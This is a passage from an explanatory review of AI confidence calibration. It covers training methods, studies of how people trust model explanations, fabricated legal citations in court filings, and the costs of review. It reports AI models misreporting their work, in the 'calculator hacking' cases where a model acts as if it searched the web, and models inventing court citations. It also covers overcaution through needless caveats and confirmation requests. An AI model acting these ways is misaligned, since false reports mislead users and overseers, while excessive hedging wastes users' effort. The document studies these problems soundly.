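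| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy in other subjects | ECE in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
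| Mathematics, calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy within the training subject. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to the model's error rate, as would happen if the model stated nearly 100% confidence every time. With the calibration reward, the AUROC rose to 0.69.

Much of the improvement comes from learning the overall success rate. Assigning that rate, 62%, to every HotpotQA answer would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, so distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones accounts for only a small part of the gain. Hathidara got a similar result when training agents to predict their own failure.

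Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 outside the training subject is still high, though it is about half that of ordinary training. When they sampled the trained model repeatedly, it could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers. A version trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis and then on mathematics reached an ECE of 0.18 in other subjects, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the original model's.

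Two experiments tested whether the improvement in calibration came from the reward or the written analysis by removing each in turn. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, and prompting a model to reflect doesn't improve its calibration much once it has learned to report near-certainty.

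### Teaching the model to report the probe's reading

Later work has looked for training methods whose benefits transfer better to other tasks. Xi and colleagues limited their method to questions about knowledge, citing a study by Jang and colleagues in which calibration did not transfer from one family of tasks to another. They use a probe only during training. The original model answers each TriviaQA question 20 times, and the probe scores each attempt. A program then replaces the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, leaving the answer and reasoning unchanged. Finally, the researchers train the base version of the model on the edited text.

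In one attempt, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave 66%, so the edited training text keeps the wrong answer and changes only the stated confidence, from 85% to 66%.

Training Qwen3-14B on text with edited confidence numbers reduced the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the three other factual datasets. Training on the same text without the edits left ECE at 0.522 on those three datasets. Accuracy rose by about 2 points in both cases, so better answers can't explain the better calibration. The model already had usable information about its reliability, and training taught it to use that information when stating its confidence.

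Surprisingly, replacing the stated confidence with the model's actual success rate on each question worked less well than replacing it with the probe's score. The success rate was the more accurate label, but the model trained on it had an ECE of 0.227 on the other three sets. Xi and colleagues think the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on what the model's activations represent. A success rate also reflects differences that the activations don't encode, which the model can only memorize one question at a time.

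An alternative method, ConfTuner, trains only the final confidence number, using a version of the Brier score. It separated right from wrong answers on the other sets better than Xi and colleagues' method did (AUROC 0.815 versus 0.783), though its ECE was slightly higher. It also produced more contradictions. When a response mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Xi and colleagues' method.

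Neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect consistent mistakes. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions, asking each test question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and every other measure of confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89. In these cases the overconfidence comes from missing information, so better reporting can't correct it.

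## Studies of people and systems that rely on confident answers

An agent's overconfidence does harm when someone acts on it. Suppose that having a person review an agent's work costs $1 per task, and an unnoticed error costs $10. If the review catches every error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. The work of an agent that claims a 92% chance of success would therefore go unreviewed. If the agent actually succeeds 35% of the time, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, the expected loss is 0.65 × $10 = $6.50 per task, instead of $1 for a review.

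| Success rate the agent claims | True success rate | What the user does | Expected loss | Lowest possible expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | accepts the work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 92% | 35% | accepts the work | 6.5 | 1 |
| 85% | 35% | reviews the work | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 98% | reviews the work | 1 | 0.2 |

As in the off-switch game, overconfidence does harm only when it changes the decision, so the agent that claims 85% leaves the user no worse off than an honest one would. The underconfident agent in the last row wastes 0.8 per task on needless review. In this example, a needless review wastes at most 1, while skipping a necessary one can lose up to 9.

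Overconfidence can also make review less effective. If a convincing explanation leads the reviewer to miss 40% of the errors, reviewing the agent that succeeds 35% of the time costs 1 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 3.6 per task. A user who knows the agent's past success rate can disregard its claims, so the harm depends on how much people believe them.

### What people infer from an explanation

Chatbots usually give users an explanation without the probability that the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each model's confidence came from its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with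 a model's answer and ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table gives the AUROC of both kinds of confidence.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had usable information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed almost none of it to readers. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people trusted the models too much. People may not be overconfident to the same degree in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and participants may have been used to better answers.

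A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the length of the models' explanations and whether the models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for a long explanation, 34 for a short one and 9 for a bare statement of the answer and confidence level. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

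People's confidence also followed the wording closely. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as those where a participant had read "not sure" about an answer with a low token probability. In these responses, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. The researchers made this selection after the experiment, although the university's announcement, UC Irvine (2025), describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence during it. The result therefore can't show whether people who saw matched wording every day would learn to use it or stop noticing it.

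Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording didn't make their answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognizing a doubtful answer helps little if the person has no better answer. In the review example, the user can pay 1 for a review, so the same improvement in discrimination would reduce losses.

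Prompting a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors into its explanations. GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered velocity. When told to express low confidence, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Whether or not the level of doubt is appropriate, the reader would get a false reason for it.

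### Advice that makes people more accurate and more overconfident

Sun and colleagues asked participants to answer a yes-or-no question, state their chance of being right, and then revise their answer if they wished. One group did this without seeing a model's answer, a second saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 before revising, and a third saw both the model's answer and its stated confidence.

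The model's advice raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. It also raised their overconfidence, by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence. Seeing the confidence did not significantly improve accuracy over seeing the answer alone. For example, people who start out 66% right and 70% sure would end up 73% right and about 85% sure if they gained 7 points of accuracy and 7.6 points of overconfidence.

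The effects depended on how sure the person and the model were. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the group that saw no advice.

| Cases | Accuracy, answer shown | Overconfidence, answer shown | Accuracy, answer and confidence shown | Overconfidence, answer and confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's confidence below the median | +8.6 | +7.0 | +11.9 | +14.1 |
| Person's confidence above the median | +2.2 | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.7 |
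| Model's confidence 80% to 90% | −3.3 | +13.3 | −2.8 | +16.0 |
| Model's confidence above 90% | +10.3 | −0.5 | +12.5 | +4.1 |

People who were already confident hardly responded to the model's advice. Those who were unsure gained the most accuracy, but their confidence rose by much more than the gain justified. The advice did the most damage when the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%. According to the line that Sun and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, its answers at 85% confidence are right only about 41% of the time, so a user who knew this would have taken that number as a reason to doubt the answer.

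People and models were mostly unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence. Unsure participants therefore got advice of roughly average quality. If models were unsure about the same questions as people, their advice would help less on the very questions where people need it.

### When better accuracy lowers the payoff

People who become more accurate can still end up worse off if they also decide how much to stake on an answer. For example, a person might be offered an all-or-nothing investment that returns 1 if the answer is right, and they invest if their confidence exceeds the cost. The table uses the figures above, in which people were right 66% of the time and 70% confident before the advice, and right 73% of the time and 85% confident after it.

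| Cost of investing | Average result before the advice | Average result after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | invests and gains 0.06 | invests and gains 0.13 |
| 0.80 | stays out, 0 | invests and loses 0.07 |

This can happen even if overconfidence stays at 4 percentage points. If investing costs 0.75, someone who is 70% sure doesn't invest, but someone who is 77% sure and right 73% of the time does, and loses 0.02 on average.

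In Sun and colleagues' general version, a person chooses an amount e to invest, which costs c(e) and returns πe if the answer is right. The true chance of being right is p, but the person believes it is p + b. They invest until the cost of a little more equals (p + b)π, when they should have stopped at pπ. A small increase in accuracy lowers the true expected payoff if

e < b × e′,

where e′ is the rate at which investment rises with confidence. If overconfidence rises α times as fast as accuracy, with α at least 1, the condition becomes e < (1 + α) × b × e′, which is easier to meet. The harm thus requires people who invest little, are already overconfident, and invest much more as they become surer. On a quiz, where there is nothing to invest, better accuracy always helps.

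The model proves that harm is possible but not that it is common. For one of the cost functions Sun and colleagues use, c(e) = exp(γe)/γ, the changes in the example lower the payoff only if π is between about 1.2 and 1.6. Below that range people never invest, and above it the advice leaves them better off. Participants in the experiment weren't asked to invest anything.

### Fabricated citations in court

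Court filings provide a large public record of people relying on false answers. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Charlotin, lists court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on material an AI system had made up, usually a citation. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed.

One of the earliest cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Three years later, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk caught fabricated quotes in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven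 false or misrepresented quotes and fined him $1,000. In both cases, after someone questioned the AI's output, the lawyers relied on the same AI to resolve the problem.

Charlotin's database of decisions involving AI hallucinations in legal filings held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and considers the total fairly small.

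Some of the decline may reflect delays in finding cases. The total grew by about 1,620 over those eleven months, but the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. If the two reports count cases the same way, about 230 of the additions were older cases that were found late, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) also found no consistent fall in the rate at which successive GPT models invent legal citations. Fewer court cases could therefore mean that lawyers are checking citations more, even if the models have not improved much.

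These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. They also miss cases. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most state trial court decisions are hard to find online. Even counts of published American decisions vary by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 such decisions in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, the two main legal research services.

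About 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. The number of AI-assisted filings from each group is unknown, so this share doesn't show that they check less carefully than lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, makes the same point about his British collection, which mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. The counts also don't record how confident the chatbot sounded. A citation without a caveat implies that the case exists, but some users may have ignored a warning.

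A benchmark can measure how often models' citations are wrong, though on test questions instead of real filings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations that 15 models gave in answers about Colombian law. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a law that doesn't exist. Another language model graded the citations, and a team of three lawyers agreed with its flags for bad citations in 91% of cases. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right and the worst got 23.1%. If filings resemble these answers, invented cases are a small, easily noticed share of their bad citations.

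The person who skips the check often bears only part of the harm. The Straits Times quotes a New York judge's warning that false citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. Suppose an unnoticed error does 10 units of harm, 4 of them to the lawyer, and a review takes effort equal to 1 unit. The lawyer then gains from a review only if the chance of error exceeds 25%, but everyone together gains once it exceeds 10%. If a calibrated agent reports an 80% chance of being right, the chance of error is 20%, so a self-interested lawyer will file the agent's work unread. Honest confidence reports alone can't close this gap, but fines and rules that require lawyers to verify their citations can.

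### Developers' records of claims about work not done

Developers can measure false claims in ordinary use because they have records of the conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models from August 2025 to March 2026. Among other behaviors, they tracked "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web.

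Before releasing a model, researchers took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new one write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. They repeated the count after release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attribute this error, their largest, mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Most of their predictions for other behaviors were within a factor of two to five.

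The observed rate is about 1 in 2,800 replies, but the denominator includes replies to every kind of request. If the model could have pretended to have searched in only one reply in 20, the rate among those replies would be about 1 in 140. By contrast, Smyth and colleagues' rate of false claims covers only runs in which the agent had left some files unopened. The sample behind the 1 in 2,800 figure also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and so omits much of the work in which a false report of completion would matter most. Another language model identified the cases, so its mistakes affect the rate too.

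OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a newer model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than false claims about work, so the comparison doesn't measure how often either model misreports what it has done.

No published field trial seems to have measured losses against a control group when an agent abstained or passed uncertain cases to a person. Such a trial would need to count the errors in the work the agent kept, the cases it passed on unnecessarily, and the errors people made on the cases they received. A low error rate in the agent's own work would not be enough, because an agent could achieve that by passing on nearly everything.

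### The cost of too much doubt

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and makes 5 errors. At the costs used above, accepting everything costs 50 and reviewing everything costs 100. If the agent flags 10 tasks, including 4 of the errors, reviewing those costs 10 and the missed error costs another 10, for a total of 20. But if it flags 60 tasks to be sure of catching all 5 errors, the reviews cost 60, which is more than the errors would have cost. The user is then better off ignoring the flags, but may also ignore the next agent's more selective warnings.

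In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the words "not sure" lowered people's confidence in the model's answer. So an agent that attaches those words to every answer would make people less confident in its right answers too, at least until they stopped paying attention to them.

OpenAI treats excessive caution as a fault. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, another system card, tests for needless requests for confirmation when evaluating deceptive behavior. The Astra card reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. Those refusals and caveats mostly concern safety rather than doubt about an answer's correctness, but they burden users in a similar way. The tests measure the models' behavior, so they don't show how many people ignore or abandon an agent that hedges too often.

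### Checks that work whatever the agent claims

The agent's confidence hardly matters if checking costs little enough. If a check costs 0.05 instead of 1 and catches every error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.5%. The user should then check the work of an agent that claims 92% confidence, even if the claim is accurate, because the chance of error is still 8%.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compare AI-written legal work with court records. But a tool that only confirms that a source exists would catch few of the errors in the Colombian benchmark, where nonexistent laws made up about 3% of the bad citations. Finding the rest requires a person or another program to read the law and compare it with the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that this work is still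 largely manual, although the paper's own automated checker found mistakes even in briefs written before language models existed.

A lookup also needs a complete and accurate record. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its checks on whether citations were real were inconclusive almost a hundred times as often for legal citations as for academic ones. Records can also contain fabrications. UNC Law Library recounts that the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented decisions to his opinion as a warning, and that Westlaw and Lexis both at first imported its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. For a few days, a lawyer who looked up the invented case in either service could have found it.
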